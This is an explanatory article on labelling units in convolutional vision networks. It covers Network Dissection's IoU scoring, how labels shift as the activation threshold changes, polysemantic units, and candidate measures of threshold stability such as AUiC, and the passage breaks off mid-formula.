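# Threshold stability and polysemanticity: when a unit in a vision network can be called interpretable

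## What does it mean for a unit to respond to a concept?

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the scene in a photograph. Each layer has a set of filters, often several hundred. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the output of the layer below and computes a weighted sum of the values under it at each position. Most vision networks then replace negative sums with zero. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's activation map. A high value in the map means that the corresponding part of the image fits the filter's weights well.

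Interpretability research tries to work out what vision networks compute internally. In this field, a *unit* usually means one filter with its activation map, which many authors call a channel, but terms vary. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, point out that some researchers use "neuron" for the whole filter, while others use it for a single position in the filter's map. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any part of a network that gives one number per input. This includes *directions*, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units. Each direction can be read as if it were a single unit.

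Training adjusts a network's weights until the final output is right often enough, and whatever the units in between respond to is a by-product. Researchers started labelling units because some of them seemed to respond to familiar things. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training data contained no labels for objects, yet unit 150 in its last convolutional layer activates on airplanes. They used the unit's peak activation to pick out airplanes in ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs, and got a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

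Labels also help people connect a network's units with what the network does. In the same VGG-16 layer, the four units that matter most for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Forcing those four units, out of 512, to output zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all the scene classes hardly changed (53.3% to 52.6%). This is decent evidence that the units matter for recognising ski resorts and that their labels are roughly right. The labels could still be incomplete, since a "snow" unit could matter for ski resorts and also respond to something else. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* adapts the same labelling method to neuroscience, using it to find words for what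 voxels, small volumes of tissue in a brain scan, respond to.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the classic labelling method, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a longer account of it. The method needs a definition of "concept" that a computer can check, so it defines a concept as a set of marked pixels.

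The marks come from Broden (the "broadly and densely labeled" dataset), which merges five existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is very uneven. The average colour has 59,250 sample images, while the average object has 491 and the average scene has 38. Broden is the *probing dataset* here, meaning the annotated images used to compare a unit's responses with concepts.

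For a given unit *k*, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass every Broden image **x** through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the values from every position in every image, and find the value *T*ₖ that only 0.5% of them exceed. This is the unit's activation threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the annotations, because maps in deep layers are much coarser than the images. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between the original positions.
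4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ. The marked pixels form a yes-or-no mask, *M*ₖ(**x**).
5. Compare this mask with the annotation *L*_c(**x**) of every concept *c*, and compute a score for each pair.
6. Label the unit with the concept that scores highest, and count the unit as a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

The score in step 5 is intersection over union, or IoU:

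$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels. The numerator is the area that the unit's mask and the concept share, and the denominator is the area that at least one of them covers. Both sums include only images that have some label from the same category as *c*, since an image without texture annotations, for instance, can't be used to judge how well a unit matches a texture. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

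Suppose, for example, that the images contain 100,000 pixels and the unit's mask covers 500 of them. The annotation "horse" covers 800 pixels, 200 of them inside the mask. The union is 500 + 800 − 200 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU for "horse" is 200/1,100, or about 0.18. The annotation "dog" covers 600 pixels, 50 of them inside the mask, so its IoU is 50/1,050, or about 0.048. Both scores exceed 0.04, and the unit gets the label "horse", which has the higher score. Half of the mask, 250 pixels, lies on neither horses nor dogs.

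A score of 0.18 is rather good by the standards of this literature, though it may look poor. The *Network Dissection* project page by Bau, Zhou and colleagues shows thirty units, picked to illustrate the method, with scores between 0.058 and 0.293. Even in these chosen examples, the unit's mask differs a good deal from the annotation. Some of the mismatch arises because the unit's activation map is coarse and, once enlarged, can't trace the outline of a horse. Some may arise because the unit also responds to other things, and the score alone doesn't separate the two causes.

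Setting the mask to cover 0.5% of the pixels also favours concepts that take up little space. IoU cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, so the mask can reach at most 0.005/0.20 = 0.025 against a colour that covers 20% of the pixels. The procedure would not count the unit as a detector of that colour, however closely the unit followed it.

IoU divides by the union because the simpler measure, the share of the unit's strong responses that fall on the concept, doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that activates on the first three. Those three all show pets, and all show animals, so the simple share gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5, so it ranks the right description above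 both the one that is too narrow and the one that is too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by corrupting the concept labels, for example by deleting half of them at random, and checking whether the score dropped. Only five passed, including IoU. This gives some support to the choice of IoU in 2017, although they regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. Their tests also change only the concept labels and not the unit's activations, so they provide little evidence about where to set the activation threshold.

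People agree moderately with the resulting labels. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit of AlexNet, an older network that they had trained on scenes, with the strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They compared only units for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, mostly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that such layers detect. Its vocabulary is also a limit in the other layers. For example, Zhou and colleagues mention that a unit might detect "the corner of a room", which Broden has no label for. Such a unit would look uninterpretable because the label is missing.

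### Two thresholds

The procedure contains two cut-points, and it is easy to run them together because the papers use the word "threshold" for both.

The *activation threshold* *T*ₖ applies to pixels and determines which responses are strong enough to enter the mask. Its value differs from unit to unit because the method fixes the share of positions above it at 0.5%. Changing that share changes the mask and every IoU score, so a different concept may score highest.

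The *detector cut-off* of 0.04 determines which units have a good enough best match to count as detectors. Moving it changes how many units qualify, but not any of the masks, scores or top labels.

| | Activation threshold | Detector cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | activation values, pixel by pixel | a unit's best IoU score |
| Setting in 2017 | top 0.5% of positions | IoU above 0.04 |
| Can change a unit's top label | yes | no |
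| Can change the number of detectors | yes | yes |

In the 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues write that their qualitative results "are insensitive to the IoU threshold", by which they mean the detector cut-off rather than the activation threshold. A stricter or looser cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network, but the ranking of the networks by interpretability (ResNet above VGG, VGG above GoogLeNet, GoogLeNet above AlexNet) stays the same. This stability across whole networks does not establish that any particular unit would keep its label under a different activation threshold, and when Zhou and colleagues varied that threshold in the journal version, labels changed.

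Neither the 0.5% activation threshold nor the 0.04 cut-off has a derivation. Zhou and colleagues say they chose a tight activation threshold to bring out fine-grained selectivity, which is a reason for a small share but not for 0.5% in particular. The 0.04 cut-off has also drawn criticism. By 2020, Bau and colleagues were taking the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%, and scoring units against 1,825 concepts marked by a segmentation model (a network that assigns labels to pixels) instead of the Broden annotations. They kept the cut-off at 4%. The airplane unit scored 9.0% under these settings, so its score isn't directly comparable with scores from 2017.

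### Units that respond to several things

Many units respond to more than one concept, unlike the units described so far, which respond to one concept with some noise. The best-known example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier for everyday objects and animals. Researchers write this unit as 4e:55.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes unit 4e:55 while explaining a technique for synthesising images. The technique starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. A single run yields a single picture, so the unit can appear to respond to only one thing. To avoid this, one can optimise several pictures at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. For 4e:55, this produced pictures of cats and foxes, as well as cars.

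In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the unit as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and they reject the idea that it responds to some visual property that cat faces and car fronts share. The synthesised pictures contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and each picture looks like one specific thing, with no sign of a blend. This argument rests on people looking at pictures, so it can't strictly exclude a shared property that nobody has thought to name, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes one.

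A unit like this is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a *monosemantic* unit responds to only one. Olah and colleagues call monosemantic units "pure". They also distinguish polysemantic units from the wider class of "multifaceted" units, which respond to several different cases whether or not the cases are related. Their example of a unit that is multifaceted but not polysemantic is one that responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which look different but are both dog heads.

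Whether a unit counts as polysemantic then depends on whether the concepts it responds to are unrelated, which is not always obvious. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) presents a neuron that activates for apples, sports and net-like patterns as polysemantic, and another that activates for elliptical shapes across many categories of object as monosemantic. Both labels seem fair, but the second depends on accepting "elliptical shape" as a concept. Someone working from a list of object names would see a set of unrelated objects. Bau and colleagues' 2017 paper has a similar case, in which unit 225 in layer 4e of a GoogLeNet trained on scenes responds to horses and dogs. They describe it as activating on a generalisation of a concept, but it would look like a unit with two meanings if "horse" and "dog" were the only labels available.

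AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* defines a monosemantic neuron as one for which a single feature determines whether it activates *strongly*, but doesn't specify how strongly. Under this definition, the same unit could be monosemantic among its top 0.5% of activations and polysemantic among its top 5%.

Other units behave this way too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several studies, from 2016 onwards, that report vision neurons firing on unrelated concepts, and *PURE* (2024) still treats the resulting ambiguity as a problem that needs a method.

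In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one unit might detect multiple concepts, but they keep only the top-ranked label for their analysis. For a unit that responds to cats and cars, this would keep one label and drop the other, just as "dog" disappeared from the invented example above. In Mu and Andreas's *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), for example, the best single label for unit 11 is "person", with an IoU of 0.072, which would easily pass the 0.04 cut-off. The paper nevertheless marks the unit as polysemantic and glosses it as "people/others".

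Suppose Network Dissection labels a unit "horse" when the mask keeps the usual top 0.5% of activations. Lowering the activation threshold adds weaker activations to the mask, and some of these may be *secondary responses*, meaning responses to something other than horses. The unit's *threshold stability* is the extent to which its match with "horse" and the label itself persist as the threshold changes. If the secondary responses are unrelated to horses, can the unit still be called interpretable?

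## What happens to a unit's label when the threshold moves?

A looser activation threshold tends to give a unit a more general label. Zhou and colleagues found this in 2017 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They varied τ, the share of positions that exceed the threshold, from 0.25% to 4%, with 0.5% as their usual value. As τ grew, more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions. When τ dropped below 0.5%, fewer object labels appeared, because the small masks missed some objects.

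They also plotted IoU against τ for two individual units, drawing a line, called a *score curve*, for each concept that ranked first at some threshold. One unit matches "painting" best and the other matches "horse" best at tight thresholds, but both match "brown" best at loose ones.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that both units are generally sensitive to brown, and that a tight threshold reveals what is specific to each. They call the curves typical, but two units are too few to show how common the pattern is. A more basic problem is that IoU favours large concepts when the mask is large, so a unit's label could change to "brown" even if the unit had no particular preference for brown.

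### Why loose thresholds favour general labels

The invented unit from the previous section has a mask that covers 500 of 100,000 pixels and contains 200 of the 800 horse pixels, which gives an IoU of 0.18 for "horse". If brown things cover 10,000 pixels, 300 of them inside the mask, "brown" scores 300/10,200, or about 0.03. It couldn't score above 0.05 even if the whole mask were brown.

Now lower the threshold until the mask covers 4,000 pixels, and suppose that these include 600 horse pixels and 2,000 brown ones.

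| | Mask of 0.5% | Mask of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| IoU for "horse" | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Highest possible IoU for "horse" | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| IoU for "brown" | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Highest possible IoU for "brown" | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The label changes to "brown", though the unit still responds to horses. The mask contains 75% of all horse pixels, up from 25%. Horses are about 19 times as common inside the mask as in the images overall, while brown is only 5 times as common, so by this measure the unit is still much more selective for horses. "Horse" now scores lower than "brown" because the mask is five times as large as all the horses together.

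With no threshold, the mask covers every pixel, and each concept's IoU is the share of pixels that the concept covers. Every unit would then get the label of the largest concept. Random masks also favor large concepts, though less strongly. A random mask over half of the pixels would contain about half of the brown ones and have an IoU of 5,000/55,000, or 0.09, which is more than twice the detector cut-off of 0.04.

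Very tight thresholds have the opposite bias, which the previous section described for a mask of 0.5%. At 0.25%, a concept that covers more than 6.25% of the pixels cannot reach the cut-off. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found fewer objects at the tight end.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, repeated the threshold test on 100 randomly chosen units at six settings, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the threshold loosened, colour labels again became more common and object labels less common. They argue that mask size can't fully explain this, though some of their reasons are stronger than others.

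One reason they give is that colours and objects have similar average areas but move in opposite directions. This argument is weak if the averages include only the images that contain the concept, because IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset. In Broden, as the previous section noted, the average colour has over a hundred times as many images as the average object. They also point out that a lower threshold increases the overlap with small concepts. That's true, but the overlap can't exceed the concept's own area, while the mask keeps growing, which is how "horse" lost in the example.

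Their best evidence comes from comparing the weakest activations with an equally large share of the strongest. The two groups get different kinds of labels, and the size of the share can't explain the difference. So the weak activations seem to occur on different things from the strong ones. This doesn't show that the weak activations respond to anything in particular, which has to be tested by labeling them separately.

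### Labelling each range of activation

When the threshold drops, the mask includes weak activations as well as strong ones. At τ = 4%, only an eighth of the marked positions would also be marked at τ = 0.5%, so the label describes a mixture of strong and weak activations. La Rosa and colleagues' method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, gives each activation range a separate label.

They first collect a unit's non-zero activations over the probing dataset and sort them into five groups with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts each value in the group with the nearest average. Because the activations are single numbers, each group is an interval. For each interval, they mark the pixels where the activation falls inside it and search for the description with the highest IoU. A description can combine up to three concepts, as in "black OR blue OR sky".

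La Rosa and colleagues chose K-means over a split at fixed percentiles because a percentile can separate activations that all belong to one concept. They settled on five groups after trying ten and fifteen, which mostly repeated the same labels and lowered the average scores. They admit that the labels still depend heavily on where the algorithm sets the boundaries.

Their main tests use the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, with Ade20K, one of the image collections merged into Broden, as the probing dataset. The next few paragraphs explain why the table below also includes a DenseNet161. "Default labels" are labels that the method also returns for untrained networks.

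| Range of activation | Average IoU, ResNet18 | Default labels, ResNet18 | Default labels, DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

The labels for the lowest activations are mostly unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or colours combined with something general like sky, and the same few labels recur from unit to unit. Their average IoU is three times that of the highest activations, which makes them look better explained than they are.

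To find out what these labels mean, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose units have not learned any concepts. Every range still got a label of this kind. So the label "black OR blue OR grey" in a trained unit's lowest range is not evidence that the unit responds to those colors. The result fits the arithmetic for random masks, where large concepts score highest by default.

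The DenseNet161 layer tested doesn't replace negative values with zero, so its lowest range contains strongly negative activations and the values near zero fall in the middle. The default labels move to the middle too, so they depend on how close an activation is to zero, not how low it ranks. Strongly negative activations usually get more specific labels, but Network Dissection's mask never includes them because it covers only the highest activations.

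"Brown" may therefore be a default label for Zhou and colleagues' painting and horse units, which would explain why two quite different units end up with the same label. But La Rosa and colleagues give black, blue and grey as examples of defaults, and many horses are brown, so a real preference for brown isn't ruled out. The two studies also use different probing datasets and forms of label, which makes the question hard to settle from the published results.

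A default label doesn't show that the weak activations are meaningless, either. Suppose a horse unit also responds weakly to cars, and its lowest range covers a large part of the images. "Car" could reach only a low IoU, like "horse" in the example, and a union of colours would score higher. The label would then not show the unit's real secondary response to cars.

### What the higher ranges respond to

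In the higher ranges, defaults nearly disappear from the ResNet18, and the labels become more informative. La Rosa and colleagues describe a pattern they call progressive specialisation, in which lower activations match general concepts, such as building or sky, and higher ones match more specific objects. Unit 455, for example, gets labels for streets in increasingly specific contexts. If a unit's labels narrow in this way, the change is fairly harmless, because the weaker responses are still related to the stronger ones.

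They also observe that the lower activations tend to surround the objects that the higher activations pick out. This could partly be an artefact of interpolation, which surrounds every strong peak in the enlarged map with a ring of intermediate values. If the peak is on a tower, the ring may fall on the rest of the building, and the middle range could get the label "building" even if the unit has no separate response to buildings.

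Unit 368's labels in different ranges include windmill, closet and amusement park. These have little to do with one another and are too specific for the default effect to explain. La Rosa and colleagues checked the labels of 128 random units by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their full range. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the highest activations, had judged 31% of units polysemantic.

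La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement behind the 85% subjective and offer the numbers only as an indication. More importantly, 93% of the ResNet18 units they checked have a default label in the lowest range. If "black OR blue OR grey" counts as unrelated to "street", a unit can be counted as polysemantic without responding to a second concept. Leaving out the default labels would make the count more informative and probably lower.

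Even the strongest activations don't fit their labels very well. In the highest activation range, an average of only 22% of a ResNet18 unit's activated area lies on the concepts in its label. For ordinary Network Dissection labels, at the top 0.5% of activations, the average is 14%. Coarse maps and units that match no concept in the dataset explain some of the mismatch, but a unit's label still can't be assumed reliable even in the highest range.

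### The same ranges with other annotations

The results so far depend on hand-drawn concept annotations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced these with annotations from a segmentation model that accepts any list of concept names. It tested 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, again using Ade20K images, and compared the two kinds of annotation within each range.

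| Range of activation | IoU, human annotations | IoU, model annotations | Concepts shared by both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The scores fall from the lowest range to the highest with both human and model annotations, so the pattern from 2023 doesn't depend on using human labels. With model annotations, the standard deviation between units rises from 0.014 in the lowest range to 0.044 in the highest, even though the average score is much smaller in the highest range. One would expect this if most units share a few default labels in the lowest range and differ from each other in the highest. The default labels depend on the annotations, tending towards "building" with human annotations and "person" with model annotations.

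In the last column, which covers the highest range, only 56% of the concepts agree, even though the unit and its activations are the same in both versions. Some disagreements are trivial. For example, one version gives "CD player" and the other "video player" for what is probably the same object. But La Rosa and Gilpin also found that 19% of the concepts involved pairs that rarely or never occur together in the images that activate the unit, which they attribute to gaps in the list of concepts. A label could likewise change between two thresholds because of a near-synonym or a missing word, without any change in what the unit responds to.

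The choice of images also matters. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart. With Ade20K as the probing dataset, "pool table" was one of the best-matching concepts in the highest range, with an IoU of 0.328, which would be an excellent score in Network Dissection. The unit may well activate on pool tables, but the label reveals little about what it does with birds.

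### Can people predict the weaker activations?

All of the scores above depend on a list of concepts and on IoU. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a test that needs neither. A participant sees two sets of nine images, one on each side of the screen. One set strongly activates a unit, and the other comes from the opposite end of the unit's activations. Two new images appear in the middle, one from each end, and the participant picks the one that fits the strongly activating set. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should do well, even if there is no word for it, and guessing gives 50%.

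The test covered nine networks, with about 84 randomly chosen units from each, and 30 people judged each unit. People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs. None of the newer or larger networks did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

This easy version covers only the extreme end of a unit's activations. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues reserved the 180 most strongly activating images as possible examples and took the next 20 as test images. The ImageNet training set contains about 1.2 million images, so every strongly activating test image came from roughly the top 0.02%.

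They then repeated the test with less extreme images for two networks, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images. The strong test images came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weak ones from the matching low percentiles. The examples stayed the same. Accuracy fell as the test images became less extreme, and the drop was already large at the 99th percentile. When the examples were synthesised pictures instead of photographs, accuracy on a harder version of the test was close to chance.

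The first step, to the 99th percentile, is quite large in terms of rank, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as a small change. About 12,000 training images activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile, compared with about 200 in the easy version. This makes the drop less surprising but no less important, since the images beyond the 99th percentile are still only 1% of the training images.

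The size of the drop also varied between units, and the easy test didn't predict it, since units that people understood well at their strongest activations did not necessarily remain understandable at weaker ones. This suggests that a good match at the strongest activations is a poor guide to how well the match will hold as the threshold drops. The harder versions did not all use the same units, but the decline also appeared in the 63 units that all versions shared.

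People may have done worse because some units have secondary responses. If a unit responds strongly to cats and weakly to cars, nine pictures of cats won't help anyone recognise a car as the more activating image. But the task would also get harder for a unit that responds only to cats. The images that activate it more weakly might show cats that are small, blurred or half hidden, and the two test images would differ less in how strongly they activate the unit. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is right, or whether both are.

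Zimmermann and colleagues considered a version of this worry. If a unit's activations formed separate peaks, one for each kind of behaviour, it would be unfair to show examples from one peak and test images from another. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they expect the examples and test images to reflect similar behaviour. This is only partly reassuring, because responses to cats and to cars could overlap in strength and still form one smooth curve, and the harder tests used networks other than GoogLeNet.

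### How far the results can be combined

The studies support the modest claim that a description based on a unit's strongest activations fits its weaker activations less well. This holds for both word labels and human judgement, which have different weaknesses. The human test is especially useful because it does not depend on mask size or default labels. None of the studies establishes how often a unit's weaker activations are responses to a second, unrelated concept, though unit 368 suggests that this does happen.

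These thresholds can't be put on one scale. Zhou and colleagues rank individual positions, so their τ of 4% means the top 4% of positions across all images. Zimmermann and colleagues rank whole images by the average of the unit's activation map. An image with one small horse could contain some of the unit's highest activations and still have a low average, so the top 5% of positions and the top 5% of images may show different things. La Rosa and colleagues use K-means to set intervals separately for each unit, so the intervals don't correspond to any fixed percentage.

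The studies also use different networks and don't follow a common set of units, so we can't use them to check whether the units whose labels change at loose thresholds are also the ones that people fail to predict. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) update the annotations but still use ResNets, so their work adds little about newer kinds of network.

One obstacle to a direct comparison has been the cost of human judgements. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost around 25,000 US dollars. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) has since introduced an automatic measure whose predictions correlate well with the human results. If it also works for less extreme images, researchers could use it on the same units and at the same activation levels as a threshold experiment.

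## How can stability across thresholds be measured?

Zhou and colleagues read their two score curves by eye. A layer has hundreds of units, so comparing units requires a number that measures how stable each unit's label is as the activation threshold changes.

As before, τ is the share of positions that exceed the threshold. Let $M_{k,\tau}$ be the mask that unit *k* produces at that share. The score curve for concept *c* is then

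$$s_{k,c}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_{k,\tau}(\mathbf{x})\cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_{k,\tau}(\mathbf{x})\cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

which is the IoU of Network Dissection with the threshold left free. A unit has one curve for every concept in the probing dataset, and its label at a given τ is the concept whose curve is highest there.

### From a curve to a number

The field has no standard summary of these curves. The three below are constructions that make threshold stability precise, although the last closely resembles a published measure. Each uses the scores at *n* chosen thresholds, τ₁ to τₙ.

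The *floor share* is the share of thresholds at which the score stays at or above some floor *f*, such as the detector cut-off of 0.04:

$$F_{k,c}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s_{k,c}(\tau_i)\ge f\big]$$

**1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A high floor share means the unit would count as a detector of the concept at most thresholds. The floor share doesn't distinguish a score of 0.05 from a score of 0.5, and it ignores whether another concept scores higher. The same floor is harder to reach at some thresholds than at others. A concept that covers 0.1% of the pixels can't score above 0.025 once the mask covers 4%, so even a perfect unit would miss the floor at that threshold.

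The *top share* is the share of thresholds at which *c* beats every other concept:

$$T_{k,c}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s_{k,c}(\tau_i)>s_{k,c'}(\tau_i)\ \text{for all } c'\neq c\big]$$

This is the most direct measure of whether a label is stable, but it ignores margins. Losing first place to "pony" by 0.001 counts as much as losing it to "car" by 0.1. A longer list of concepts also gives a label more chances to lose first place. A concept can also stay first with a very poor score because nothing else on the list fits better.

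The *normalised area* is the average height of the curve divided by its peak:

$$A_{k,c}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}s_{k,c}(\tau_i)}{\max_i s_{k,c}(\tau_i)}$$

The normalised area uses the whole curve, so a tiny change in one score can't flip the result. But it measures the curve only relative to its own peak, so a unit that matches "horse" with an IoU of 0.01 at every threshold gets a perfect 1. The normalised area therefore means little without the peak score.

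These summaries can give conflicting results for the same unit. In the earlier example of the invented horse unit at two thresholds, "horse" has a floor share of 1, a normalised area of 0.89 and a top share of only 0.5.

### How the range of thresholds affects the result

All three summaries depend on which thresholds they include. For example, a unit's top concept might be "horse" until the mask covers 1.5% of the positions, and a different concept from then on.

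| Range of τ | Top share, evenly spaced thresholds | Top share, equal ratios between thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% to 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25% to 4% | 33% | 65% |
| 0.25% to 50% | 3% | 34% |

The unit is the same in every cell. Zhou and colleagues used thresholds up to 4% and La Rosa and colleagues up to 50%, so top shares computed over those ranges wouldn't be comparable. Spacing thresholds by equal ratios is probably the better default for IoU, because the highest possible score depends on the ratio between the areas of the mask and the concept.

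That ceiling also lowers the normalised area of a perfect unit, meaning one that ranks every pixel of the concept above every other pixel. If the concept covers 0.8% of the pixels, the unit's score rises to 1 at τ = 0.8% and then falls to 0.2 at 4%, because the mask keeps growing after it has covered the whole concept. Over evenly spaced thresholds from 0.25% to 4%, its normalised area is only about 0.44.

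Dividing each score by its ceiling would fix this, and the perfect unit would then score 1 at every threshold. The correction is safe for tracking one concept across thresholds, but not for choosing between concepts. At the tight threshold, the invented horse unit would score 0.59 for "brown" and 0.29 for "horse", because 60% of its mask is brown and the correction removes the penalty for overly broad descriptions.

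The alternative is to vary the activation value θ instead of the share τ. A unit that outputs 1 on horses and 0 elsewhere then has the same mask at every threshold between 0 and 1, so its curve is flat. However, the result depends on the scale of the activations. Squaring a unit's activations leaves their ranking unchanged, so it hardly affects a curve drawn against τ, but it stretches some parts of a curve drawn against θ and compresses others.

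### Measures that vary the detector cut-off

In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced the Area Under inspectability Curve (AUiC) to measure how well the units of a layer line up with concepts. They worked with networks that label every pixel of a street scene.

They start by replacing IoU with a mean of two IoUs, one for the unit's response and one for its complement, the pixels where the unit does not respond:

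$$\mathrm{mIoU}_{k,c}(\theta)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|M_k\cup L_c|}+\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|\overline{M}_k\cap \overline{L}_c|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}}|\overline{M}_k\cup \overline{L}_c|}\right)$$

Here $M_k$ is the mask at activation value θ, and a line over a symbol marks the complement. mIoU is meant to reduce the advantage that IoU gives to large concepts. Losch and colleagues could test this well because they had trained one layer so that each unit stood for a known concept. Plain IoU matched a unit trained on wood to "brown" and one trained on lamp shades to "painted", while mIoU matched them to "wood" and "shade". mIoU was not always right. It matched a unit trained on hair to "person", with "hair" a close second.

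These scores look high because even a blank mask gets an mIoU close to 0.5 for a rare concept. Its IoU with the concept is 0, but its complement covers the whole image and so overlaps almost perfectly with the concept's absence. If the concept covers a share *p* of the pixels, the blank mask's mIoU is (1 − *p*)/2. The score of 0.55 for "hair" corresponds to an ordinary IoU of roughly 0.1. A blank mask also scores higher for rare concepts than for common ones, so mIoU has a mild size bias in the opposite direction. The invented horse unit would keep its label at τ = 4% under mIoU, with 0.55 for "horse" and 0.53 for "brown", so a label's stability depends partly on which score is used.

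The next step is to choose the activation threshold. For each pair of unit and concept, Losch and colleagues take the value that gives the highest mIoU, and then label the unit with the concept that does best at its own best threshold:

$$\theta^*_{k,c}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathrm{mIoU}_{k,c}(\theta),\qquad c^*=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{mIoU}_{k,c}(\theta^*_{k,c})$$

Finally, they count how many of the layer's *K* units exceed a detector cut-off ξ, and integrate over all cut-offs from 0.5 to 1. Writing $m_k$ for the unit's best mIoU,

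$$\mathrm{AUiC}=\frac{2}{K}\int_{0.5}^{1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[m_k\ge\xi]\,d\xi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}2\max\left(0,\,m_k-0.5\right)$$

The second expression follows because a unit passes every cut-off between 0.5 and its own score. AUiC is therefore the average of the units' best scores, rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. Removing the arbitrary cut-off of 0.04 is an improvement, but AUiC uses each unit's score only at its best activation threshold. A unit with an mIoU of 0.75 at one threshold and 0.5 at all the others contributes as much as a unit that scores 0.75 at every threshold.

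Choosing the threshold this way makes sense when stability isn't the question. A fixed share of 0.5% fails for units that output only 0 or 1. If such a unit is on at 5% of positions, the threshold is 1, no output exceeds it, and the mask is empty. In one layer of such units, Network Dissection's default settings found a concept for 4 of 25 units, while the optimised thresholds found one for 20.

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, adapt AUiC into two scores for a set of directions. They return to plain IoU and integrate over cut-offs from 0 to 1. If $\phi_i$ is the IoU of direction *i* with its own label, the same algebra gives

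$$S^1=\int_0^1\sum_i\mathbf{1}[\phi_i\ge\xi]\,d\xi=\sum_i\phi_i$$

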